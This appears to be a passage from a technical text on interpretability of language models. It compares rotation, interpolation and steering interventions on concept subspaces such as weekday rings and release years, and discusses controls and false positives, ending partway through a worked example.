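2. Multiply them by a rotation matrix Q. In a plane, a turn by the angle θ changes (a₁, a₂) to (a₁ cos θ − a₂ sin θ, a₁ sin θ + a₂ cos θ).
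3. Put the new coordinates in place of the old ones, and leave everything outside the subspace as it was.

As a single formula, with I for the identity matrix,

h′ = h + B(Q − I)Bᵀ(h − μ).

Rotation preserves the length of the activation's component inside the subspace. If that length is *r*, rotating the component by θ in a plane moves the activation a distance of 2r sin(θ/2).

Three other common interventions have similar formulas. Here v is a fixed vector, α is a strength, and hₛ is the activation for a second input, the source.

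| Intervention | New activation | Effect on the concept's part |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | h + B(Q − I)Bᵀ(h − μ) | turns every value by the same angle |
| Adding a vector | h + αv | shifts every value by the same amount |
| Deleting the subspace | h − BBᵀ(h − μ) | sets every value to the average |
| Interchange intervention | h + BBᵀ(hₛ − h) | copies the source's value |

In code F, adding (−2, 0, 0, 0) changes red to blue and green to yellow, but it moves blue and yellow objects to −3 on axis 1, which matches no colour. A quarter turn in the colour plane changes every colour to another colour.

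Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, list several variants of deletion, which replace an activation with zeros, an average, noise, or an activation from another input. They warn that zeros and noise can take a network outside the range of activations it normally produces. Rotation has a milder form of this problem because real rings aren't perfectly regular.

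The choice of μ also matters, since context can shift a whole ring. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, collected about 50,000 snippets of web text that ended in a weekday and ran them through Llama 3.1 8B. Activations for the same weekday were scattered by 0.65 of the ring's radius. Most of this scatter came from contexts that moved all seven days together, and only 0.23 remained after they subtracted each context's average over the seven days. The shift is therefore about 0.6 radii, so turning by one day around the overall average would misplace the result by about 0.5 radii, more than half the distance between neighbouring days. Computing μ from copies of the same text with different weekdays avoids this error.

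### Criteria for a coherent change

A rotation produces a *coherent change* if it meets four conditions:

- The network behaves as if the concept had another valid value, and larger turns bring up the values in the right order.
- Its answers about other concepts stay the same.
- The effect depends on the angle in a way that the researcher predicted beforehand. For *n* evenly spaced values on a ring, each step should take 360/n degrees.
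- The output stays fluent.

Fluency is the weakest of these. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, applied random rotations that targeted no concept to high-variance subspaces of ten language models, and only 4 to 9 per cent of the outputs were broken or incoherent. Fluency may also depend on the length of the activation. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) separated changes in angle from changes in length in seven models. The angle mostly determined the concept, while the length could determine whether the output stayed usable under strong interventions.

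The dependence on angle is less likely to arise by accident, partly because rotations have to compose. Turning by one day twice should have the same effect as turning by two days once. *When Do Composition Errors Change Decisions?* (2026) tests this with fitted matrices instead of exact rotations. For each shift of *b* days, one matrix maps a day's coordinates to those of the day *b* days later. In the small model Qwen3-0.6B, the composition error was 0.02 at layer 3 and 0.45 at layer 24. In SmolLM3, a linear readout could still recover the day at depths where the fitted shifts no longer composed. Being able to read a value at a layer therefore doesn't guarantee that shifts between values compose there.

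The same matrices did change answers when applied in SmolLM3 at the position where the model writes its answer. From layer 28 onwards, they moved the answer by *b* days in 64 to 73 per cent of cases. Without any intervention the model answered 73.8 per cent of the questions correctly, so there was little room to do better. Matrices fitted to shuffled pairs of days succeeded in 9 to 21 per cent of cases. The paper still describes the fitted matrices as a partial summary of the model's behaviour, because in some prompts they also made correct answers wrong.

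### What each account predicts

In a subspace that one concept uses densely, a rotation turns one value of that concept into another. A quarter turn in the colour plane of code F takes red to blue, blue to yellow, yellow to green and green to red. Shape doesn't change, because the rotation doesn't affect its plane.

In a plane spanned by two unrelated superposed features, rotation instead changes how strongly each feature is present, without moving through the values of a single concept. Suppose one axis represents that a text is in French and the other that it is a recipe. A French text that isn't a recipe has coordinates (s, 0), and rotating by θ gives (s cos θ, s sin θ). At 45 degrees both features are present at 71 per cent of full strength. At 90 degrees the French feature is gone and the recipe feature is at full strength. At 180 degrees the French coordinate is −s, which a ReLU treats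 as absent, so neither feature is active.

Smooth control by rotation is therefore not evidence of a dense subspace. *Angular Steering* (2025) adjusts a language model's behaviour continuously by rotating its activations in a heuristically chosen plane. If the plane contains one feature's direction, turning towards that direction strengthens the feature under either account.

In code S, colour occupies axes 1 to 3 and shares axes 2 and 3 with shape. Because colour has three dimensions, rotating it requires choosing an axis to rotate about. A half turn about axis 1 reverses the signs of coordinates 2 and 3, which swaps red with green and blue with yellow, but also swaps circle with star and square with triangle. The red circle at (1, 1½, 1½, ½) moves to (1, −1½, −1½, ½), which is exactly the green star. Checking only colour would miss the change in shape. A half turn about axis 2 changes the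 same red circle to blue, but the remaining shape component, (0, ½, −½, ½), matches no shape and is equally far from circle, square and star.

Adding the difference between two colour vectors doesn't detect this overlap, because it works for every shape in both code S and code F. Rotation does detect the overlap, because it turns everything in the subspace, including any part of another concept's vector that lies there.

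In code C, a quarter turn in axes 1 and 2 moves every corner of the cube to another corner, so the result is always a valid object. The random assignment determines which object it is. Of the fifteen other objects, three differ from the original only in colour, three only in shape and nine in both, so on average only a fifth of objects change in colour alone.

These contrasts are much weaker in a wide network. A half turn moves the activation by 2r, which in a residual stream of width 4,096 typically changes the reading along an unrelated random direction by 2r/64, or about 0.03r. A threshold can remove a change that small, so a superposed code whose planes overlap only by chance would pass the test for side effects, just as a factored one would. The code would fail only if its planes overlapped much more, like the two timing planes that Zhang and Marin-Llobet measured at 54 degrees to each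 other. A half turn in one of those planes could move the coordinates in the other by up to 1.2r.

The two accounts can also make the same predictions for the steps themselves. Seven mutually exclusive features can share a plane by pointing to the corners of a heptagon, much like the polygons in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues. A turn of 51.4 degrees takes each feature to the next. This arrangement differs from a dense ring in its behaviour at the angles in between.

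### The weekday and month experiments

Engels and colleagues carried out the best-known interventions of this kind in 2024, on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. One task used prompts such as "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is". Combining the seven days with durations of one to seven days gave 49 prompts. The other task used 144 prompts such as "Let's do some calendar math. Four months from January is". They scored a model as correct if it ranked the right day or month above the others.

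| Model | Weekdays correct | Months correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

GPT-2 has rings for both concepts but does no better than guessing, which would give about 7 correct answers for the first and 12 for the second. So a ring in the activations doesn't prove that a model can calculate with it.

Engels and colleagues set the angle on the ring directly instead of turning it by a fixed amount:

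1. They took the activations x at the position of the starting day or month and reduced them to their top five principal components, Wx.
2. They fitted a matrix P by least squares so that PWx was as close as possible to the point (cos 2πα/7, sin 2πα/7), where α is the number of the day. For months, they divided by 12.
3. They replaced the activation with x* = x̄ + WᵀP⁺(circle(α′) − PWx̄), where x̄ is the average activation, P⁺ is the pseudoinverse of P and circle(α′) is the point for the new day.

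This intervention puts the new day on the ring and sets everything outside the plane to its average. The averaging is meant to stop other parts of the activation, which might also carry the original day, from interfering with the result.

They repeated this for every prompt with each of the six other days or eleven other months, which gave 294 interventions for weekdays and 1,584 for months. They measured the effect by comparing the model's scores for the original answer and for the answer implied by the new day or month. For three baselines, they replaced the whole activation with the one from a prompt containing the new value, replaced only its top five principal components, or replaced the whole activation with the average.

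In the early layers, changing the ring alone had almost the same effect as replacing the whole activation, particularly for weekdays. It usually did better than replacing the five components, though that comparison isn't quite fair because the baseline left the rest of the activation in place, with any traces of the original day. The effect fell off around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day or month to the final position.

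They also tried a plane they had found without the arithmetic prompts, by clustering the directions of a sparse autoencoder. At layer 8 of Mistral, the average score difference was −2.58 for the fitted plane and −2.01 for the autoencoder's plane, where a more negative number means a stronger effect. At layer 6, the plane fitted at layer 8 had no useful effect (0.03), while the autoencoder's plane still gave −2.32. This makes it less likely that the ring is a product of fitting to 49 prompts.

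Finally, they placed the activation at points inside and outside the ring. For Mistral's layer 5, they tried 21 radii, from 0 to twice the normal radius, and 100 angles, and recorded which day the model ranked highest. The plane divided into sectors, so the angle largely determined the answer. The order of the sectors is more informative than their straight edges, because if each day's score is a weighted sum of the two coordinates, doubling the radius doubles every score and the same day still ranks highest.

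### A ring or seven separate directions

The fitting procedure could have found a ring even if the network had none. Suppose a network gave each weekday its own direction, orthogonal to the other six. Some plane would still show the seven days as a regular heptagon in calendar order, and other planes would do the same for any other order. Setting the angle to Wednesday's would still raise Wednesday the most.

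The effect would be smaller, however, because seven such points vary in six dimensions and the plane holds only two of them. With a linear readout, changing the activation only within the plane would have on average one third of the effect of replacing the whole activation, or two elevenths for the twelve months. Engels and colleagues found nearly the full effect in the early layers, which fits a real ring much better. Later layers aren't linear and might amplify a small difference, so a fit to the days in shuffled order would have been a useful control. The ring also appeared in the top two principal components at many layers, whereas with seven equally long orthogonal directions no two components would stand out.

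These experiments are weaker evidence about whether the weekday plane is separate from other concepts. Averaging removed everything else from the activation, so the test couldn't show whether the other content would have survived the intervention. The model could read the duration from the duration's own position in the prompt. The experiments establish that the plane is sufficient to set the day, which both a factored code and a superposed code with a weekday plane would predict.

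### Steps around the ring

On a dense ring, equal turns should have roughly equal effects. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, reported smooth transitions between neighbouring days when they moved activations along a curved path at layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B. Gupta and colleagues moved around the same kind of ring in equal steps at layer 2, mostly in sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." The model's output changed little near each weekday and quickly in between, while steering at layer 28 gave a smoother response.

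They then measured how strongly a small change at layer 2 affected the activation at layer 28. This sensitivity had seven minima, one at each weekday, which extended inwards and outwards from the ring like the spokes of a wheel. To test whether the pattern arose only because the model has seven words for weekdays, they removed those words from the output and measured again. The pattern weakened but remained. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the weekdays behave more like seven states arranged in a circle than like a continuous ring. They add that low sensitivity may not reliably indicate which activations a model normally produces.

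They also tested Engels and colleagues' suggestion that the ring represents time continuously. The suggestion was based on activations for "very early" and "very late" on a given day, which lay slightly towards the previous and the next day, respectively. If the angle encodes the time, moving halfway to the next day should change the model's predicted time by about twelve hours. In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", it changed the prediction by less than 0.02 hours.

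A move of equal size outside the weekday plane, along the direction separating late from early, changed the prediction by 1.8 hours one way and 1.1 the other. A move of the same size in a random direction had almost no effect. Time of day therefore seems to have its own direction, unaffected by rotating the weekday. The main clock-time direction was 88 degrees from the weekday plane, close to the 88.7 expected for a random direction in 4,096 dimensions. This angle is as consistent with a superposed code as with a factored one.

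### Arithmetic without turning the ring

A model does not necessarily add days by turning the ring, even if changing Monday to Tuesday on the ring moves its answer by one day. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B uses a different method. They ran interchange interventions in subspaces trained to make the swaps succeed. For example, swapping the month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should give December, two months after October. Just before the perceptron of layer 18, swaps of the starting value and of the offset each worked more than 95 per cent of the time. After that perceptron, the success rate for the starting month dropped by about 80 points, which suggests that the model had combined the two inputs.

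But they could not reliably find a ring at the final position, where this happens, until layers 22 to 25. The model instead adds ordinary numbers. For six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and later converts 14 to February. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part of the activation from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. Copying in the other direction made it answer 14, or sometimes 114.

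The model represents these sums on several rings, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. This allows a more demanding rotation test, because changing the sum requires turning each ring by a different angle. To change 7 to 6, the ring of period 2 must turn back by 180 degrees, the ring of period 5 by 72 and the ring of period 10 by 36. The model's answer to "four months after March" should then change from July to June. Feucht and colleagues set the angles this way, using directions fitted only on addition problems, and shifted the answers towards the intended months, weekdays and hours. They also had to make the rings ten times larger than normal, so the intervention wasn't a pure rotation. They take this as a sign that the rings may not be enough to override the rest of the computation.

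A coherent change at the month's position therefore shows where the model stores its input. The answer can move by the right number of months even though the model converts the month to a number before adding.

### Noise and scrambling

Adding noise to a concept's subspace is a cruder test. It shows whether the network uses the subspace but not how values are arranged in it. In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026) fitted subspaces for dates and times of day in Llama 3.2 3B on half the data and tested on the other half. They then added noise at the first layer, at the end of the date or time. Noise in as few as two dimensions of the fitted subspace lowered accuracy on questions about who did something first or who was born in a given season. Noise in random subspaces had no detectable effect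 below 100 dimensions.

This model has width 3,072, so a random subspace of 100 dimensions contains on average only about 3 per cent of the squared length of any given direction. The null result for random subspaces therefore follows from geometry, whichever code the network uses. The damage from noise in the fitted subspace also fits both accounts, because noise on colour's axes would make colour harder to read in code S too. Only questions about shape would show the difference between them.

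Guda's scrambling experiments rotated subspaces of higher dimension. He removed the direction of the word the model was about to predict, then ranked the remaining directions by how much activations varied along them between prompts. He applied a fixed random rotation at about 70 per cent of each model's depth, at every generated token. Rotating the twelve directions of greatest variation changed the first token for 64 per cent of prompts, and in 42 per cent of outputs the model started a different kind of response, such as giving writing advice instead of continuing a story. Rotating the next sixteen directions changed the first token for 28 per cent of prompts and the kind of response for 9 per cent. Rotating a random twelve-dimensional subspace changed the kind of response in 1.5 per cent of outputs.

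Sustained rotation was necessary because later layers can undo a single rotation. In a separate test, Guda rotated a smaller high-variance subspace, of about four dimensions, once at an early layer. This initially turned the subspace's content about 102 degrees from its original direction, but in the seven models without a mixture-of-experts design, the content was back within two degrees of that direction by the second-to-last layer. A failed rotation at an early layer is therefore poor evidence that the network doesn't use a subspace.

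Guda also compared changing direction with changing length in the several thousand remaining dimensions. Scrambling the direction left 6 per cent of outputs unchanged, while halving the length left 39 per cent unchanged. He concludes that direction matters more, but the two changes weren't equally large. Scrambling typically moves a vector by 1.4 times its length, and halving moves it by 0.5 times. For small changes, the effect on the output probabilities grows roughly with the square of the distance, so one would expect an eightfold difference from size alone. The measured difference was about sixtyfold, so direction still has a substantial effect after allowing for size.

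### Controls for rotation experiments

The most common control rotates the activation in a random subspace of equal dimension. This is a weak control because an activation usually has very little of its length in a random plane, so the rotation hardly moves it. A second control should move the activation in a random direction by the same distance as the real rotation, 2r sin(θ/2). Neither control accounts for high-variance directions, which tend to matter more than others, so the researcher can also rotate the activation in the plane of an unrelated concept whose values are equally far apart.

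An intervention can also often produce the target value without really controlling the concept. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) studies how models choose between values that hold in different contexts, which it calls "mental spaces". In Qwen2.5-3B, simple hand-built interventions produced the target value in 58 per cent of held-out cases, which was no better than the paper's baseline for answers that reach the output by other routes. The paper reports its causal results as margins above that baseline. A learned subspace of four dimensions gave full control, but training can also find an intervention that works for the wrong reason.

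Measuring side effects requires inputs that the intervention should not affect. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tests each intervention on held-out inputs about a third concept, neither the source nor the target of the change. In Llama 3.1 8B, the paper's main method scored 0.56 for causing the intended change and broke 21 per cent of these unrelated answers. A simpler method broke only 6 per cent but scored 0.16 for the intended change. A low rate of side effects is therefore meaningful only if the intervention also works.

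Holding out prompts guards against fitting to particular wordings, but the same seven days or twelve months still appear in both halves of the data. A stricter test would hold out values, for example by fitting the ring for months using only January, March, May, July, September and November, which lie 60 degrees apart. Rotating by 30 degrees should then produce the held-out months, such as February and April. If each month had its own separate direction, there would be no reason to expect this, because the six fitted months would contain no information about where the others lie.

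## Interpolating between two values of a concept

Rotating an activation one step around the weekday ring changes Monday to Tuesday, and rotating it half a step puts it between the two. Researchers use such in-between points to test whether a concept's values lie in order along a path or each have their own direction. The criterion for success depends on the concept, because some values have nothing between them.

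### What a midpoint should mean

Release year is a graded concept. If a network stores years densely and in order, some path from the activation for 1960 to the one for 1980 should pass through the activation for 1970. If each year has a separate direction, the midpoint between 1960 and 1980 has those two features at half strength and no 1970 feature. A meaningless midpoint is therefore evidence against a dense code for years.

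The days of the week form a cycle of only seven values. A path around the ring from Monday to Thursday should pass through Tuesday and Wednesday, but no day lies between Monday and Tuesday, so the points between them need not mean anything to the network. The step-like responses that Gupta and colleagues found at layer 2 are therefore compatible with a ring of seven ordered days.

Shapes are discrete and have no order. In code F, the midpoint between circle and star is the origin of the shape plane, which is also the midpoint between square and triangle. This point can't stand for any shape, although the code uses the whole plane. Real models may keep discrete values further apart. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) describes separate basins, or stable regions of activation space, along directions for refusal and for language. It also reports that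 steering from English to Chinese worked better when aimed at the other basin than when applied at a fixed strength.

A midpoint might also express uncertainty between two values. Gupta and colleagues tested this with prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." As the prompts became less certain, activations moved from one day towards the centre of the ring, rather than around it towards the other day. For evenly split prompts, the average radius was 21 to 27 per cent smaller than for fully certain ones, while the angle to the nearest day hardly changed.

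### Straight paths across a ring

On a ring of radius 1, the midpoint of the straight line between two days *k* steps apart has radius cos(180°·k/7).

| Steps apart | Radius at the midpoint | Length of the arc divided by the straight distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.03 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 1.38 |

A straight path from Monday to Thursday therefore passes close to the centre, where activations rarely fall. Even the evenly split prompts for days two apart had an average radius of 0.43 on this scale. For neighbouring days, the straight and curved paths almost coincide, so successful steering along a short straight line doesn't show that the code is straight.

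The ratio in the last column of the table is a common measure of curvature. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) estimated it for activations related to traits such as power-seeking. Many pairs of activations had a ratio well above 1, and the distribution of ratios differed between traits. In artificial data with adjustable curvature, the paper's curved steering method had the largest advantage where curvature was high. *PersonaManifold* (2026) likewise found that straight and curved paths between personas nearly overlap where the surface is locally flat.

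When the ring is flat, the straight path from Monday to Thursday still crosses the sectors for Tuesday and Wednesday in order, so leaving the ring doesn't by itself make a model skip days. If each day's score is the inner product of the activation with that day's vector, Tuesday and Wednesday score highest at the midpoint, though by a smaller margin than on the ring.

Skipping Tuesday and Wednesday requires more dimensions. Suppose the code adds a second ring in another plane, with a third of the first ring's radius and twice the angle between consecutive days. Monday then has the highest score for the first half of the straight path from Monday to Thursday, and Thursday has the highest score for the second half. Seven orthogonal directions, one per day, would produce the same jump.

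### Curved paths in activations and outputs

Wurgaft and colleagues compared straight and curved steering on four tasks in Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks asked for the day, month, letter or age a given number of steps after a starting value. The researchers worked at the last position of layer 28 and fitted two curves for each task:

1. They reduced the activations to 64 principal components and averaged those with the same correct answer. All prompts whose answer was Wednesday gave one average, for example.
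2. They fitted a *cubic spline*, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces, through these averages. This is the *activation manifold*. For days and months the curve closes on itself.
3. They averaged the model's output probabilities in the same way, with one extra class for all tokens that aren't values of the concept.
4. They took square roots of these probabilities, which places each distribution on a sphere, and fitted a second spline there. This is the *behaviour manifold*.

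The square roots make ordinary distance proportional to the *Hellinger distance* between two distributions, ‖√p − √q‖/√2.

A straight path between the average activations h₀ and h₁ is h(t) = (1 − t)h₀ + t h₁, with *t* running from 0 to 1. A curved path instead interpolates between the positions u₀ and u₁ along the spline, so h(t) = s((1 − t)u₀ + t u₁), where *s* gives the activation at each position. Wurgaft and colleagues placed 50 points on each path, substituted them into the model for 16 prompts and recorded the outputs.

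To measure how natural the outputs were, they calculated the distance between each output distribution *p* and the nearest distribution *q* on the behaviour manifold, using −log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ), which is zero when the two are identical. They then added up these distances along the path. Curved steering reduced the total by a factor of 2.8 on average.

| Task | Prompts | Total distance, straight path | Total distance, curved path | R² of path recovered from behaviour | R² of straight line |
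|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 49 | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 84 | 1.09 | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 48 | 6.95 | 2.42 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 909 | 13.49 | 5.21 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

Probability moved through the values in order along curved paths, but jumped between values that aren't neighbours along straight ones. Near the midpoint of the straight paths, unrelated tokens sometimes had more probability than any single value. Goodfire's summary of its work, *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, gives a weekday example in which the straight path leads the model to predict tokens that aren't days.

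The last two columns of the table come from an experiment in the opposite direction. Wurgaft and colleagues chose 20 target distributions along the behaviour manifold, then searched for a path of activations that would produce them. The search started from a straight line, could change only the first 32 principal components, and didn't use the activation manifold. The R² measures how closely the resulting path followed that manifold. In all four tasks the path followed it more closely than the straight line did, although the match was modest for ages.

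They also trained a small network to predict video frames of a car in a valley. Position is a graded concept, and here the points between two positions had a clear meaning. Frames decoded along the curve showed the car moving smoothly up the hill, while frames decoded along the straight line showed it blurred or in an ambiguous place.

The reverse experiment is less convincing for the car. Wurgaft and colleagues defined "behaviour" as a probability for each position, calculated from the distance between the activation and that position's average activation. An activation path that matches the behaviour manifold must therefore stay near those averages. The decoded frames don't have this problem, because a separate part of the network produces them.

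### What the fitted curve guarantees

A curve fitted through the average activations for Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday passes through those days in order even if each has its own orthogonal direction. A straight line from Monday to Thursday would then skip the two days between them, as Wurgaft and colleagues observed. The difference between the two paths is therefore good evidence about how to steer, but much weaker evidence that the days lie in a dense, ordered subspace.

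Distances along the activation manifold correlated with distances along the behaviour manifold at 0.99 for weekdays and 0.999 for ages. But if two curves pass through the same values in the same order at roughly even spacing, both distances are nearly proportional to the number of steps between values, so a high correlation is almost guaranteed.

Straight-line distances are more informative here. If each value had its own orthogonal direction, all of equal length, every pair of values would be equally far apart, and these distances couldn't correlate with anything. For ages, where the comparison used only the 91 averages, straight-line distances had a correlation of 0.36 with distances along the behaviour manifold, which suggests that nearby ages have more similar activations. For days and months, the averages formed a loop in the top two principal components. The researchers used this loop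 to derive each value's position on the curve without using the calendar.

Straight steering replaced the whole activation, whereas curved steering replaced only the 64 fitted components and kept the rest of the prompt's own activation. This favours the curved path, so some of the difference in naturalness may not be due to the path's shape. A straight line within the same 64 components would be a fairer baseline.

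Layer 28 is also close to the output, and each average is taken over prompts with the same answer. The smooth changes there may mostly reflect how the model converts scores into probabilities, since Gupta and colleagues found step changes at layer 2 with the same arithmetic prompts.

### Moving a mean without its standard deviation

A continuous quantity is a better test of interpolation. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched that distribution. Researchers can therefore read the model's estimates of the mean μ and standard deviation σ from its outputs, and check whether an intervention on the first estimate also changes the second.

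With the standard deviation fixed at 100, the average activations for means from 300 to 700 lay on a smooth curve. Steering halfway along a straight line between the average activations for 300 and 700 brought the output mean to 500 but made the standard deviation much too large. Steering along the curve also brought the mean to 500, and it kept the standard deviation close to 100.

The broad distribution on the straight path may reflect a valid but less certain estimate by the model. An even mixture of the two original distributions would have a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 224. When Sarfati and colleagues switched the input from a mean of 300 to one of 700, the model's own output also broadened, and took about 300 numbers to narrow again. The broadening is still a side effect of steering, because the aim was to change μ without changing σ.

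The curved path succeeds because all the averages on it came from inputs with σ = 100, so a path through them should keep σ near 100. A stricter test would fit the change in μ at one value of σ and apply it at another.

Sarfati and colleagues also steered with classifiers, a method that assumes less of the answer in advance. They trained a classifier with one direction for each mean, interpolated between these directions and added the result to the activation. The standard deviation stayed about the same while the mean rose from 300 to 500, but they claim this only for that part of the range.

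An independent reproduction with the same model confirmed the curved activations and the advantage of curved steering, both along the activations and with the classifier directions. Sarfati and colleagues had also estimated the classifier direction for a mean of 350 from those for other means, and reported a close match to the trained direction. The reproduction found a substantially weaker match, even with the original code. The directions still changed smoothly with the mean, but the evidence that they can predict the direction for a missing mean is less secure.

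### Why the two estimates don't simply add

A factored code would represent the two estimates as a sum of two parts. Sarfati and colleagues tested this by fitting one curve for μ at σ = 100 and another for σ at μ = 500, then adding the two changes to predict the activation for other combinations. The predictions didn't match the measured averages. The independent reproduction also found this mismatch, and its errors grew towards the corners of the grid of combinations.

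The formula for the normal distribution suggests a reason. The logarithm of the probability of a number *x* is

log p(x) = (μ/σ²)x − x²/(2σ²) + constant.

Near the output, the model must produce scores of this form. The coefficient of *x* combines μ and σ, so when σ halves from 100 to 50, a given change in μ must change the scores four times as much. No sum of one part for μ and one for σ can do this, whatever the angle between their subspaces. A sum of one part for μ/σ² and one for 1/σ² could. The failure therefore rules out a factored code for μ and σ, the two quantities the researchers named, at least near the output, but another pair of quantities might still have separate parts.

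This model represents the mean along a curve, but the same formula shows that the task doesn't require one. If σ is fixed, the scores change in proportion to μ, apart from a term that doesn't affect the probabilities, so a straight line of activations could produce them if the output layer were exactly linear.

### Steering the release year of songs and films

Real text rarely lets a researcher fix everything except one concept. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, introduces the *Manifold Probe*, which fits a concept's curve while other concepts contribute to the same activation. It assumes that the contributions add, without requiring their subspaces to be orthogonal. The method has four steps:

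1. Find a smooth function f₁ of the concept's value that a linear readout of the activations can predict as accurately as possible.
2. Find further functions f₂, f₃ and so on in the same way, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones.
3. For each function, use regression to find the direction uₖ along which the activations change with it.
4. Add the results to get the curve φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + …, where *z* is the concept's value.

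An ordinary probe for year tests only whether the number can be read out. The Manifold Probe can also detect other features that the network represents, such as whether the year falls in the 1970s. It distinguishes the direction used to read a feature from the direction that stores it.

Modell applied the probe to Llama 2 7B, using 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020, and fitted it on half of them. The most predictable function was almost the release year. The first five functions roughly separated the decades after a rotation that made them easier to interpret. For 17,381 places in the United States, many of the functions picked out individual states.

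For the steering experiment, Modell fitted a three-dimensional curve for release year at each layer. For each of 1,400 held-out works, he added 100φ(z) to the activation at the end of the title and asked the model for the release year. He repeated this for target years from 1950 to 2020 and measured the probability of an answer within two years of the target.

The completions moved towards the target years, so different points on the curve had different, ordered effects. Success peaked at layer 8 or 14, depending on the decade of the work. It dropped sharply after layer 15, and steering had no effect from layer 20 onwards. Success also varied considerably with the target year. The model was about as likely to answer with a year as without steering, except when the targets were in the 1950s.

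This is better evidence for an ordered code than the weekday paths are, because years are graded and the probe's curve only has to be smooth and need not pass through every year's average. But the added vector was a hundred times as long as the fitted contribution, so the experiment shows that the directions along the curve have the right effects, not that the model normally produces activations like the steered ones. The fit also included works from every period, so the experiment doesn't test whether the curve predicts years left out of the fit.

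The method also assumes that release year is independent of everything else in the activation. Genre and medium probably vary with year, so the fitted curve may include some of their contributions. Checking that the model still answers with a year wouldn't detect a change in the genre it represents.

### Side effects on a second concept

Together, the experiments support dense, ordered coding of some concepts, and the evidence is best for graded ones. They don't establish whether those concepts have subspaces orthogonal to those of other concepts, because a path can run smoothly from 1960 to 1980 along directions that another concept also uses.

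*MANCE* (2026) proposes that, among interventions with the same effect on the target concept, those that keep activations within their natural region better preserve other concepts. Testing this requires measuring a second concept and comparing interventions that have equal effects on the target concept. Most of the weekday, letter and age experiments do neither.

Wurgaft and colleagues examined two factors in another task. They assigned unrelated words to the points of a 5 × 5 grid and gave Llama 3.1 8B a random walk of 2,048 words across it. The model learned which words were neighbours, and its activations formed a curved sheet. Steering along a row changed the horizontal position and left the vertical position almost unchanged, and steering along a column did the reverse.

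They call this "factored control", but it doesn't require a factored code. The fitted sheet passes through the average activation for every point of the grid, so a path along a row visits the points of that row in order. This would be true even if the points had unrelated activations, as in code C. In a factored code, the change from the second column to the third would also be the same vector in every row.

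The sheet's shape also allows its horizontal and vertical parts to overlap. Wurgaft and colleagues describe the sheet as roughly a hemisphere. A simple dome with coordinates (x, y, −x² − y²) is the sum of a horizontal part, (x, 0, −x²), and a vertical part, (0, y, −y²). Both parts use the third axis, so the code is additive but not orthogonal.

A curve that works for steering may come from a related concept rather than the one a researcher fitted it to. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) studied two-digit arithmetic in three language models. They fitted shapes such as circles and helices to quantities such as carries and answer digits, then removed the directions of related quantities and fitted the shapes again. They counted a shape as the concept's own if the evidence for that shape grew stronger, and as inherited from a related quantity otherwise.

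In 81 per cent of 1,330 cases, the shape was inherited. Interventions on inherited shapes changed the model's output about as often as interventions on the concept's own shapes. In activations without preprocessing, 78 to 91 per cent of concept pairs had subspaces closer together than chance would predict.

The rule is strict, because a shape that the removal leaves unchanged also counts as inherited. Some inheritance is unavoidable in arithmetic. The last digit of 23 × 17 depends only on 3 × 7 = 21, so any code for that product already contains a code for the digit. Steering along the digit's curve could then change the answer by changing the model's values for the product and the carry.

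## When a subspace intervention misleads

Kumar and colleagues found in arithmetic that a curve can steer a model's answer through a related quantity. A subspace intervention can also succeed where the network doesn't store the concept, and it can fail where the network stores the concept in an orderly but non-linear way. So a change in behaviour after changing a subspace doesn't by itself show that the network stores the concept there.

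### A direction made of two unrelated parts

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) describe the best-known false positive. An interchange intervention along a direction changes the output only if the activation's projection onto that direction differs between the two inputs and moving the activation along it affects later layers. These two properties can come from different components of the direction. One component, which they call *causally disconnected*, tracks the concept but has no effect on later layers. The other, which is *dormant*, would affect the output if it changed, but it has the same value on all normal inputs.

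For a two-dimensional example, suppose a network represents a yes-or-no concept as *s*, which is 1 or −1, and passes *s* straight to its output layer. A perceptron on a parallel route has the activation (s, 0). The output layer ignores the first coordinate of this activation and adds twice the second, *y*, to *s*, so the output is s + 2y. Since *y* is normally 0, the output is normally *s*, and the perceptron contributes nothing.

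Now take the direction v = (1, 1)/√2 and swap from an input with s = 1 into an input with s = −1:

1. The original activation is (−1, 0), with a reading of −0.71 along v. The source's is (1, 0), with a reading of 0.71.
2. The swap adds the difference, 1.41, times v, which is (1, 1).
3. The new activation is (0, 1), so *y* is now 1.
4. The output is −1 + 2 = 1, the same as for the source.

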